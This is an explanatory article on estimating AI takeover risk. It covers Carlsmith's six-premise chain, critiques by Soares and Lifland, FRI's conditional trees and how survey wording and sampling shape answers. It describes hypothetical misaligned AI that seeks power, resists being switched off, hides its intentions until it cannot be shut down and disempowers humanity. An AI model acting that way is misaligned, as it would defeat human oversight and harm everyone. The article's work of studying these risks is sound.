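# Estimating the probability of each step in an AI takeover scenario by polling groups

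## What is estimated when a takeover scenario is split into steps

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. It has never happened, so researchers can't estimate its probability from past cases and have to ask people for their judgement. Some ask a single question about the whole outcome, such as how likely a takeover is this century. Others split the scenario into events that would have to happen in turn, ask how likely each event is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the answers.

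Much of the work that estimates takeover risk by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps goes back to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joe Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Other people later assigned their own probabilities to the same premises.

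### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of an event on the assumption that certain other events have happened. P(B given A) is the share of the cases with A in which B happens too:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the probability that both events happen, P(A) × P(B given A). A third event adds a third factor:

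P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of events.

Suppose a commuter's first train runs late on 30% of evenings, and when it does, she misses her connection half the time. When she has missed her connection this way, there is a 20% chance that the last train home is also cancelled, because the storm that delayed the first train is often still blowing. Her chance of spending the night at the station through this sequence of events is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 3%. Out of 1,000 evenings, the first train is late on 300, she also misses her connection on 150, and the last train is cancelled as well on 30.

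The rule is exact even when the events are not independent, but every probability after the first must be conditional on the earlier events having happened. Averaged over all evenings, including those with fine weather, the commuter might miss her connection 16% of the time, and the railway might cancel the last train 8% of the time. Multiplying 30% by those two averages gives about 0.4%, roughly an eighth of the right answer. A person estimating the steps of a takeover can make the same mistake by judging the fifth step from the world as it is today instead of assuming the first four steps have already happened.

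### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware). An "advanced" system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can count as one. A "planning" system makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. It is "strategically aware" if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from switching it off. AlphaGo plans, but it isn't strategically aware because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith deliberately set a lower bar than "superintelligence" to include weaker systems, some of which might pose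 little threat.

The danger Carlsmith has in mind is misaligned power-seeking, in which a system seeks power that nobody meant it to have, because something is wrong with its objectives. His March 2022 lecture, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, explains misalignment with the example of an employee. Giving a bad presentation is a failure of competence, but an employee who steals the firm's money in some clever way is competent and trying to do the wrong thing. A system meets the safety standard in the premises if it never seeks power in this misaligned way on the inputs it actually receives, whatever it might do in other circumstances. Carlsmith told his audience that he used 2070 as the deadline to remind them that they would probably live to see the claims confirmed or falsified.

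The table gives the premises in plain words with his original figures from April 2021. The last column multiplies them as it goes down.

| By 2070: | Probability, given the premises above it | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
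| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in these ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
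| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In the last premise, an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. A takeover in the ordinary sense has already happened at premise 5, where the cumulative probability is 5.4%. Premise 6 adds a judgement of value, so someone who expected AI systems to make good use of the future could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth.

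Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He based the 65% for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by studies at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He put incentives at 80% because planning and awareness of the world seem useful for so many tasks, leaving 20% for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do those tasks instead. He found premise 3 harder to estimate and put it at 40%. Developers train systems by selecting for behaviour they can measure, and they do not directly control or understand the objectives that result, which is a reason for a high number. But a system has to behave well only in the conditions it actually encounters, testing should catch many problems beforehand, and fear of regulation or lawsuits should make companies wary of systems they have doubts about.

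Carlsmith's 65% estimate for premise 4 is conditional on the earlier premises. He wrote that the chance of very damaging failures "goes up a lot" once one assumes premises 2 and 3, since people are then probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to use. He did not go higher than 65% because he expected smaller accidents first, which might prompt a proper response, and because everybody has a strong interest in avoiding losses on that scale. For premise 5, he pointed out that disempowering the whole species goes far beyond causing a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He admitted that he had thought little about premise 6.

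Carlsmith called these numbers unstable and subjective, and reported that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind that day. When he entered high-end figures for the premises, the product was about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to above 10%. He explained in the lecture that the increase came especially from premises 2 to 5, though he had not settled on new figures for them. Raising those four premises to 94%, 47%, 77% and 47%, an increase of at most 14 percentage points each, and leaving the other two unchanged nearly doubles the product, to about 10%.

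### Direct and multiplied estimates

The 5% is a multiplied estimate, which is the product of the conditional probabilities of all the steps. A direct estimate is the probability a person gives for the whole outcome without multiplying. The two often refer to different events, which is easy to overlook when comparing them.

Multiplying the premises gives the probability that all six are true. A catastrophe could also happen by a disjunctive path, which skips at least one of the listed steps. For example, Carlsmith notes that somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident even though it did not look attractive, and that a system too limited to count as APS might still seek power. He therefore treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and would add "a percentage point or two" for these other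 paths. Whether that is enough is a matter of judgement and cannot be derived from the chain rule.

A respondent whose step probabilities multiply to 5%, but who directly estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe at 15%, has not necessarily made a mistake. The other ten points might come from routes to the same outcome that don't require all six premises, from a later deadline, or from other kinds of catastrophe, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong humans, which Carlsmith leaves out. Only a direct estimate of the probability that all six premises are true by 2070 should match the product exactly.

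Readers who are already sure that APS systems will be feasible before 2070 can drop that condition by setting premise 1 to 100%. The product of Carlsmith's other five figures is then 7.9%.

### Why people split the question

If one person directly estimates the probability of takeover at 5% and another at 50%, neither can tell from the estimates alone whether they disagree about how fast AI will progress, how hard it is to make AI safe, or how well governments will react. Carlsmith told his audience that the detailed argument makes it easier to "pin down which claims are doing what work" and where a listener might disagree. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* also describes an institutional motive. The team's early goal was for a thoughtful person who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff to be able to follow their views on AI and either come to agree or tell them where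 they were going wrong.

It does work this way in practice, at least sometimes. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, answered the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers, got 3%, later thought about 4% more accurate, and could say that the main difference was his greater optimism about possible remedies. (He added that the difference was tiny next to the uncertainty on both sides.)

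The split also shows which steps matter most to the conclusion. Carlsmith's third premise is about how hard it is to build safe systems, and his fifth is about whether society could contain a disaster already under way. If new evidence made either premise certain and left his other figures unchanged, the total would rise from 5.1% to 12.8%. Certainty about the sixth, that disempowerment would be bad, would raise it only to 5.4%.

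When a scenario is split into steps, each probability depends on the exact wording of its step, and other authors split the same scenario differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for instance, has separate claims that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals and that such systems will seek power, while Carlsmith's third premise combines the two. The review's claim about timing also says "not-too-distant future" instead of 2070. An estimate for one of Carlsmith's premises therefore can't simply be applied to a claim in the review. Carlsmith also worried that a long list of premises might make the overall probability too low, a problem known as the multiple-stage fallacy, though he noted that a short list can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

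### Four tests of reliability

Four properties affect how far anyone should trust estimates like these, and a set of estimates can have some of them without the others.

A person's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. The chance that something happens and the chance that it does not must add up to 100%, and a sequence of steps can't be more likely than its least likely step. The appendix to Carlsmith's report allows a slightly harder check. There he restated the argument in three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), building safe ones is much harder in the sense of his original premise 3 (35%), and deployed systems then disempower humanity to the point of catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. His six original figures imply a 5.1% chance of catastrophe in cases where all three of these premises are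 true. Dividing 5.1% by 65% × 35% gives nearly 23%, so the last figure should have been at least that, not 20%. The discrepancy is well within the noise he admits to, and coherence is a modest standard, since coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong.

The next property is stability, which means that a respondent should give about the same answer when a question is reworded or repeated. Carlsmith's answers swung with his mood, which counts against his estimate. Wording can matter just as much. In expert forecasts from 2017 that Carlsmith cites, the median probability that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, it was 3% or 10%. He thought these answers were too inconsistent to give the specific numbers much weight. He also reworded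 his own premises in positive terms, asking for the chance that each would turn out false, and arrived at a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which agreed with his original estimate. That agreement is weak evidence, as he more or less said himself, because he was used to the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. A better test would put the two wordings to different people.

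Agreement between groups matters because the members of any one group may share a bias. If machine-learning researchers, professional forecasters and people who work on AI risk all gave similar answers, it would be harder to attribute the result to the choice of respondents. Carlsmith warned that the people he discussed the subject with most were "heavily" selected for concern about it, and that he was too. When groups disagree widely, at least some of them must be far from the truth. Agreement doesn't prove that the groups are right, though, because several of them may have read the same few authors.

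Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many different events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. Calibration is the test that most directly concerns truth, but nobody can apply it directly to a takeover, because it requires many forecasts with known outcomes. A takeover of this kind could happen only once, and would probably leave nobody in a position to check the forecasts. If 2070 passes without a takeover, that will be weak evidence about who was right, and it will come decades too late to be of use. A forecaster who said 5% gave that outcome a 95% chance, and one who said 40% gave it 60%, so the evidence would favour the first by a ratio of only about 1.6 to 1.

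The individual steps are of limited help in checking forecasts. If a premise turns out false, answers to the later questions that depend on it can't be scored. Premise 1 should get an answer by 2070 at the latest, but Carlsmith said he had not worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, where strangers bet on an outcome and a judge has to decide who won. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as a forecaster's record on questions that have resolved, and it is uncertain how well a record on elections or oil prices predicts accuracy on events with no precedent.

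## Splitting the scenario into steps

### The outcome and the deadline

Anyone splitting a scenario has to define the outcome first, because it determines which steps belong. Carlsmith's outcome is a permanent loss of human power that ruins the future, though people could survive it. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead asked about extinction, which they defined as the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. A permanent AI government over billions of living people would therefore count only under Carlsmith's definition. FRI's definition could include a plague that terrorists engineered with an AI system's help, which Carlsmith excludes because his premises cover only systems that seek power themselves.

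Setting a deadline also makes a question about whether people will lose control partly a question about how fast AI will progress. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, assigned the three premises in Carlsmith's appendix probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the remaining 23% came from the chance that dangerous AI would take longer to arrive than he expected, and he thought humanity's odds would be much better if it came after 2070.

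Intermediate steps may also need dates. FRI's interviewers first asked about events by 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these years worked poorly for people who expected rapid progress, so the interviewers let respondents choose their own years.

### Routes that a chain leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the outcome only if every step is necessary. Suppose the steps multiply to 5%, and there is a further 4% chance that the same outcome happens in a way that skips at least one of them. These two cases can't both occur, so the total probability is 9%. The chain would miss almost half the risk even if every number in it were right.

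Carlsmith discussed this problem in his replies to Soares. He thought that almost any story of catastrophe from power-seeking AI would include his premises about timing, damage, disempowerment and catastrophe. He was less sure that it would include his premises about strong incentives and the difficulty of building safe systems, since people might build dangerous systems without much incentive or mishandle an easy problem. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the total risk.

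The total risk is the product of the step probabilities divided by the share of the total risk that the chain covers. If Carlsmith's 5.1% covered only half, the total would be 10.2%. The "percentage point or two" he would add for other paths implies that the chain covers roughly 72% to 84%. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, got 30% by multiplying his own probabilities for the steps. He put the chance of any existential catastrophe brought about by AI at 35% to 40%, though that figure also includes disasters without power-seeking.

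### The dispute over Carlsmith's framing

Soares also had an objection that would apply even if every step were necessary. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will put each step at around 50%, so their total for n steps tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares suspected that he was prone to this too, so he estimated the six premises and got 69%, eight points below his answer for three. The gap was in the direction he had predicted, but he had made both sets of guesses quickly, so this is only an anecdote.

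Carlsmith's positive wording, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, doesn't resolve this objection. Catastrophe by the route he describes requires all six premises to be true, so one false premise is enough to avoid it. A respondent who answers 50% every time gets a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe under one wording and a 63 in 64 chance of avoiding it under the other. These results are equivalent, and both come from the structure of the list.

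Soares wanted a chain of steps leading to survival to set against the chain leading to catastrophe. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. That implies a 77.5% risk of catastrophe, whereas the same moderate attitude produces a low risk when applied to Carlsmith's list.

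Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that humanity might survive without one of the three conditions. If survival is certain when all three hold and 30% likely when at least one fails, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 22.5% + (77.5% × 30%), or about 46%. A list of things that must go right is therefore open to the same criticism as a list of things that must go wrong, since it may include conditions that aren't necessary.

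He replied more broadly that some claims do require several separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Splitting up a claim like that is correct, and the skill is in dividing an argument where its uncertainties are separate. If one underlying cause would make several premises true together, he would make that cause a premise. He thought three steps were about the minimum for AI risk: the technology arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

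Soares argued that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and had been considering changing his fifth premise to reflect a closer link between the two steps. When one step nearly guarantees the next, asking about them separately adds little information and gives respondents another chance to hedge.

Soares, posting as So8res (2022), later set out his own view more fully in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He lists well over a dozen things that need to go right in world politics, technical research and the leading AI companies, and puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He anticipates the charge that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and concedes that the items are correlated. A civilisation competent enough to solve one problem would probably solve others, so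 the chance of survival is higher than the product of their individual probabilities, but he doesn't expect that much competence. A list can also leave out doubtful steps as well as include unnecessary ones, and a commenter called titotal pointed out that the post assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

Lifland objected that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture a particular system or group of systems and ask whether it would take over, which makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a takeover, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%, so a high answer may be right even though it feels overconfident. Lifland instead compared the problem to a board game, in which players often aim for a strong position from which they will probably win. For AI, that position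 would be a lasting state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity.

Carlsmith agreed that it is important to reach a state in which no one deploys such systems. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future as a whole would involve too many other things, including human misuse of AI, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that some of this was out of scope but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. A poll can address his point without changing the outcome being estimated by asking whether *any* developer will deploy a dangerous system before the deadline and reminding respondents that there may be many developers.

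Listing many routes to disaster can push the total too high in much the same way. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a true chance of 0.5%, the total is 5%. A respondent who feels that 0.5% is too dismissive and says 3% for each will get 30%. People who describe AI risk as disjunctive rarely write down such a sum, so this inflation is harder to catch than an error in Carlsmith's table, where anyone can inspect the six figures.

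### How a list changes the answers

Psychologists have studied this with more ordinary problems. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used diagrams called fault trees, which sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. Some of the participants were mechanics, and one group of them saw a full tree with seven main branches, including faults in the ignition and fuel systems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

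The missing causes still existed, so the second group should have moved all of those cases into "all other problems". If the first group had assigned 40 cases to the three branches, for example, the catch-all category should have grown by 40. It grew by only about half as much as it should have. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause to be more important when it was presented as two branches instead of one. Adding detail to the branches had only small effects.

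Given the first result, a respondent who has just worked through six premises will probably add too little probability for "any other route", as the mechanics did with the incomplete tree. Respondents also have no experience of AI takeovers to draw on, whereas a car mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) gives a general account of such effects. Tversky and Koehler argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Unpacking" a possibility into its components usually makes it seem more likely. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though both describe the same event. People might take the longer description as a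 hint that the researcher thinks the event is likely, so Tversky and Koehler ran a test without such hints. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Unpacking the alternative instead makes the original possibility seem less likely. Poll designers can therefore influence the result without saying anything false. A poll that lists five ways for AI systems to take over should get higher estimates than one that simply says "takeover", and a poll that lists five ways governments and companies might prevent it should get lower estimates.

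In later experiments, Wisniewski and his co-authors found that unpacking an event into untypical examples lowered its judged probability, apparently because people interpret a category in terms of the examples they are given. If so, a takeover question illustrated with bizarre scenarios might get lower answers than one with no examples. Support theory also implies that the judged chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below that. So wording can affect the answers even when a question has only two possible answers.

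All these experiments concern lists joined by "or", in which any one item is enough. They support the worries about missing routes and about inflated lists of routes. They don't show that people underestimate a chain joined by "and", which is what Soares suspected.

### Trees instead of chains

A branching tree avoids the problem of necessary steps by keeping the cases in which a step fails:

P(outcome) = P(A) × P(outcome given A) + P(not A) × P(outcome given not A)

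A chain uses only the first term. In a tree, event A can be anything whose occurrence would change the forecast, even if it isn't necessary for the outcome or a cause of it.

McCaslin and colleagues built their "conditional trees" from such events. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they worked with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a record of accuracy on resolved questions. In an interview of about an hour, each person gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They then named events, usually for three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. The interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. A team of writers then turned the ideas into 75 precise forecasting questions.

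Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers kept 13 for closer study and put 11 of those in a main survey, which allowed about 20 minutes per question. Eleven experts answered random selections of its questions. At the start, the experts' average probability of extinction was 16.8%, and the superforecasters' was 0.25%.

The researchers scored each question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that its answer would be expected to remove. The score can be written with the entropy H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), which is largest at 50% and falls to zero when someone is certain:

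Score = 1 − [P(A) × H(P(outcome given A)) + P(not A) × H(P(outcome given not A))] / H(P(outcome))

One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance, and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, elections or the internet. If that happened, the forecaster would raise the extinction forecast to 10%. For the numbers to be consistent, the forecast if it did not happen must be about 0.05%. These forecasts give the event a score of 25%, which is very high. The score would be 0.6% for someone who thought the event 30% likely but would raise their extinction forecast only from 0.1% to 0.15% if it happened.

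The table gives average scores for five of the questions.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems prevent many people from using their money, voting, moving freely, going online, or getting housing or work | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
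| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Spending on computing is high, experts agree that making AI safe is very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently safe | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters mostly wanted to see actual harm before changing their minds, while the experts cared more about whether anyone had learned to make capable systems safe. But the evidence for any ranking of the questions is weak. Only four to eight people answered each question, none of the differences between questions' average scores were statistically significant, and each of the superforecasters' two highest scores was due to a single respondent.

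Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. All of these scores come from the superforecasters' own predictions of how they would react, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested checking from 2030 onwards whether the forecasters change their minds as they said they would.

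Seven of the superforecasters also completed a full tree for four events. Each person gave a probability to all 16 combinations of the events happening or not happening, and estimated the risk of extinction in each. In a simplified version with two of the events, the forecasters gave a 2.82% chance that AI would cause the million deaths described above and that experts would also judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and soon affordable. They put the risk of extinction in that case at 6.21%. A chain through both events would therefore give a 0.18% risk of extinction, but the forecasters' total was 0.94%. More than four-fifths of their estimated risk was in branches where at least one of the two events never happened.

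That 0.94% was well above the 0.25% of the earlier survey. Two of the seven had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues thought that events in the intervening months or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios might have caused the change. Support theory would predict an effect from the exercise, because the exercise unpacks extinction into the many ways it could happen.

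A tree also takes much more work. Each additional event doubles the number of combinations, so a full tree for six events like Carlsmith's premises would have 64. Even the four-event version was so laborious that FRI gave it only to superforecasters. For busy respondents, a practical compromise is a short chain followed by a question about the chance of the same outcome if at least one step fails.

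### Tests for a good step

The most important test for a step in a chain is whether the outcome requires it. A designer can apply the test by assuming that the step never happens and trying to describe how the outcome could still occur. Carlsmith's fifth premise, about disempowerment, is necessary because a takeover without disempowerment is a contradiction. His second premise, about incentives, does poorly on this test, as he recognised.

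A step should also be observable, so that people could later agree on whether it had happened. A trillion dollars of damage is fairly easy to observe. Carlsmith's third premise is harder to observe because it compares the difficulty of building safe and unsafe systems, and nobody will measure the cost of the safe systems that developers failed to build.

Ambiguity is a problem even among people who have read the whole argument. Soares found that Carlsmith's definition of an APS system didn't match his own idea of a dangerous one, answered using his own, and acknowledged that this might explain some of their disagreement. FRI's question writers drafted several versions of each event and looked for cases in which a question would resolve "yes" though the feared event hadn't happened, or "no" though it had. They defined "power-seeking" as an episode in which developers have to try to disable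 or destroy an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has done something on a list that includes hacking and taking control of weapons. They also considered how much mental effort each question demanded, since a definition that covers every case may be too long for respondents to keep in mind.

A value judgement should not be a step, because two people can agree on everything that will happen and still give that step different probabilities. Carlsmith's sixth premise is a value judgement, so a poll about takeover can stop at the fifth and include a separate question about how bad the result would be.

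These tests can conflict. FRI's writers could make their events concrete because events in a tree don't have to be necessary for a takeover. A chain that used the $5 million shutdown as a step would leave out every takeover by a system that hid its intentions until nobody could shut it down.

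## Choosing whom to ask and wording the questions

### Who answers

No group is expert in every step of a takeover scenario. A machine-learning researcher knows a lot about whether engineers will be able to build the systems in Carlsmith's first premise, but may know little more than a layperson about whether anyone could contain the disaster in his fifth. A poll's results therefore depend on whom its organisers invite and which of them reply.

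Organisers can find AI researchers through lists of published papers, so that the organisers' own opinions don't affect who is chosen. But researchers can publish papers on AI without thinking about losing control of it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many experts who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) recounts that he also found two camps: people who see AI as a controllable tool and give catastrophe a low probability, and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent and give catastrophe a high probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such people would probably give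 high answers about feasibility and might give low ones about harm, so selection may push researchers' answers in either direction.

AI safety specialists know the arguments best, but many of them chose the work because they already thought the risk was high. They are also hard to list, so organisers tend to find them through contacts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on AI's harms. The researchers found them through their own database, nominations by colleagues, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. They invited 826 people from the database or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 (20%) of those completed the survey. The rest of the sample, about 40%, must therefore have nominated themselves or come through the networks.

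The non-profit Palisade Research had a similar problem when it interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies in 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledged using its own contacts, that people with something to say were most likely to agree, and that safety teams were over-represented. Geoffrey Irving, one of the first twelve people in the series, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

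Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within a few years. On such questions, predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right, and that habit may make their estimates of the probability of a takeover too low. But they don't necessarily expect slow technical progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports three groups' predictions of when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Doubts about the technology may therefore not explain why the superforecasters in FRI's study of conditional trees gave extinction a much lower probability than the experts did.

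Online readers and audiences select themselves, and the result depends heavily on what attracted them. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 users of Metaculus, a site for forecasting all kinds of subjects, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%. Selection can't explain the whole gap, because the Harvard organisers asked about severe disempowerment as well as extinction, offered ranges instead of letting people give any number, and added a parenthesis about AI development continuing "unimpeded".

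A polling company can draw a reasonably representative sample of the general public, but few of the people in it will have studied the subject, and their answers may depend on recent news. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, starting the day after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for slower development. In each country, between 55% and 65% chose an answer that described AI destroying humanity as at least a moderate risk, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. On average, 12% agreed that it would almost certainly happen. An answer such as "moderate" can't be multiplied by another step's probability, and one person may use the word to mean 2% while another means 30%.

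### Three wordings of one question

The best evidence on how wording affects researchers' answers comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has run four large surveys of the field under Katja Grace. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied (Grace and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It asked each participant one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This outcome is close to a takeover but also includes extinction that no AI system intended.

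| What causes the outcome in the question | Deadline | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 10% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% |

The mean for the general wording (top row) was 16.2%, three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates.

The median answer to the question about losing control of AI systems was twice as high as the median for the question about AI advances in general. It should have been lower, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to this outcome. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were random samples of the same population. One explanation, from the support theory described in the previous section, is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier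 to imagine. Adding a deadline made no difference to the median. Either researchers expect nearly all of the risk to come within a century or they paid little attention to the date.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The figures for that round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
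|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Replies | 2,778 (15%) | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general wording: median | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general wording: mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by | 2047 | 2042 |
| All occupations have a 50% chance of being automatable by | 2116 | 2098 |

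The mean rose by only about two points, so opinion changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median tends to stay at 5% until slightly more than half of respondents say 10% or more, and then it jumps. When AI Impacts pooled the 2024 answers to all three wordings, 51% of respondents had given at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had switched to an answer below 10%, the pooled median would have been below 10% too. The lower response rate might also have changed the mix of respondents. The answers predate the events of 2025 and 2026, and people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for people to survey.

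The last two rows of the table show a much larger effect of wording, which Carlsmith had already noticed in the 2017 forecasts. In 2024, researchers expected machines to do every task better than people 56 years before machines could take over every occupation, though it is hard to see which occupation such machines could not take over. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't fully understand the gap. In a poll about steps, a first step worded in terms of "tasks" may therefore get a far higher probability than one worded in terms of "jobs".

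### Whether the surveys exaggerate the risk

In *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", several researchers said that the 2023 results were biased towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought that many were written from the existential-risk point of view, and he objected that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. The three questions in the table above don't require that assumption. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Others pointed to funding from supporters of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with such risks, and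 to the absence of the main AI ethics conferences from the list.

About 85% of the researchers invited to take Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) never answered. A commenter called lilly suspected that researchers who weren't worried had been less likely to open the survey and would have given different answers.

Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered $50 to attract people with no interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction put them off. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Her strongest evidence is that the median answer was also 5% among people who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little", who are unlikely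 to have joined out of concern about extinction.

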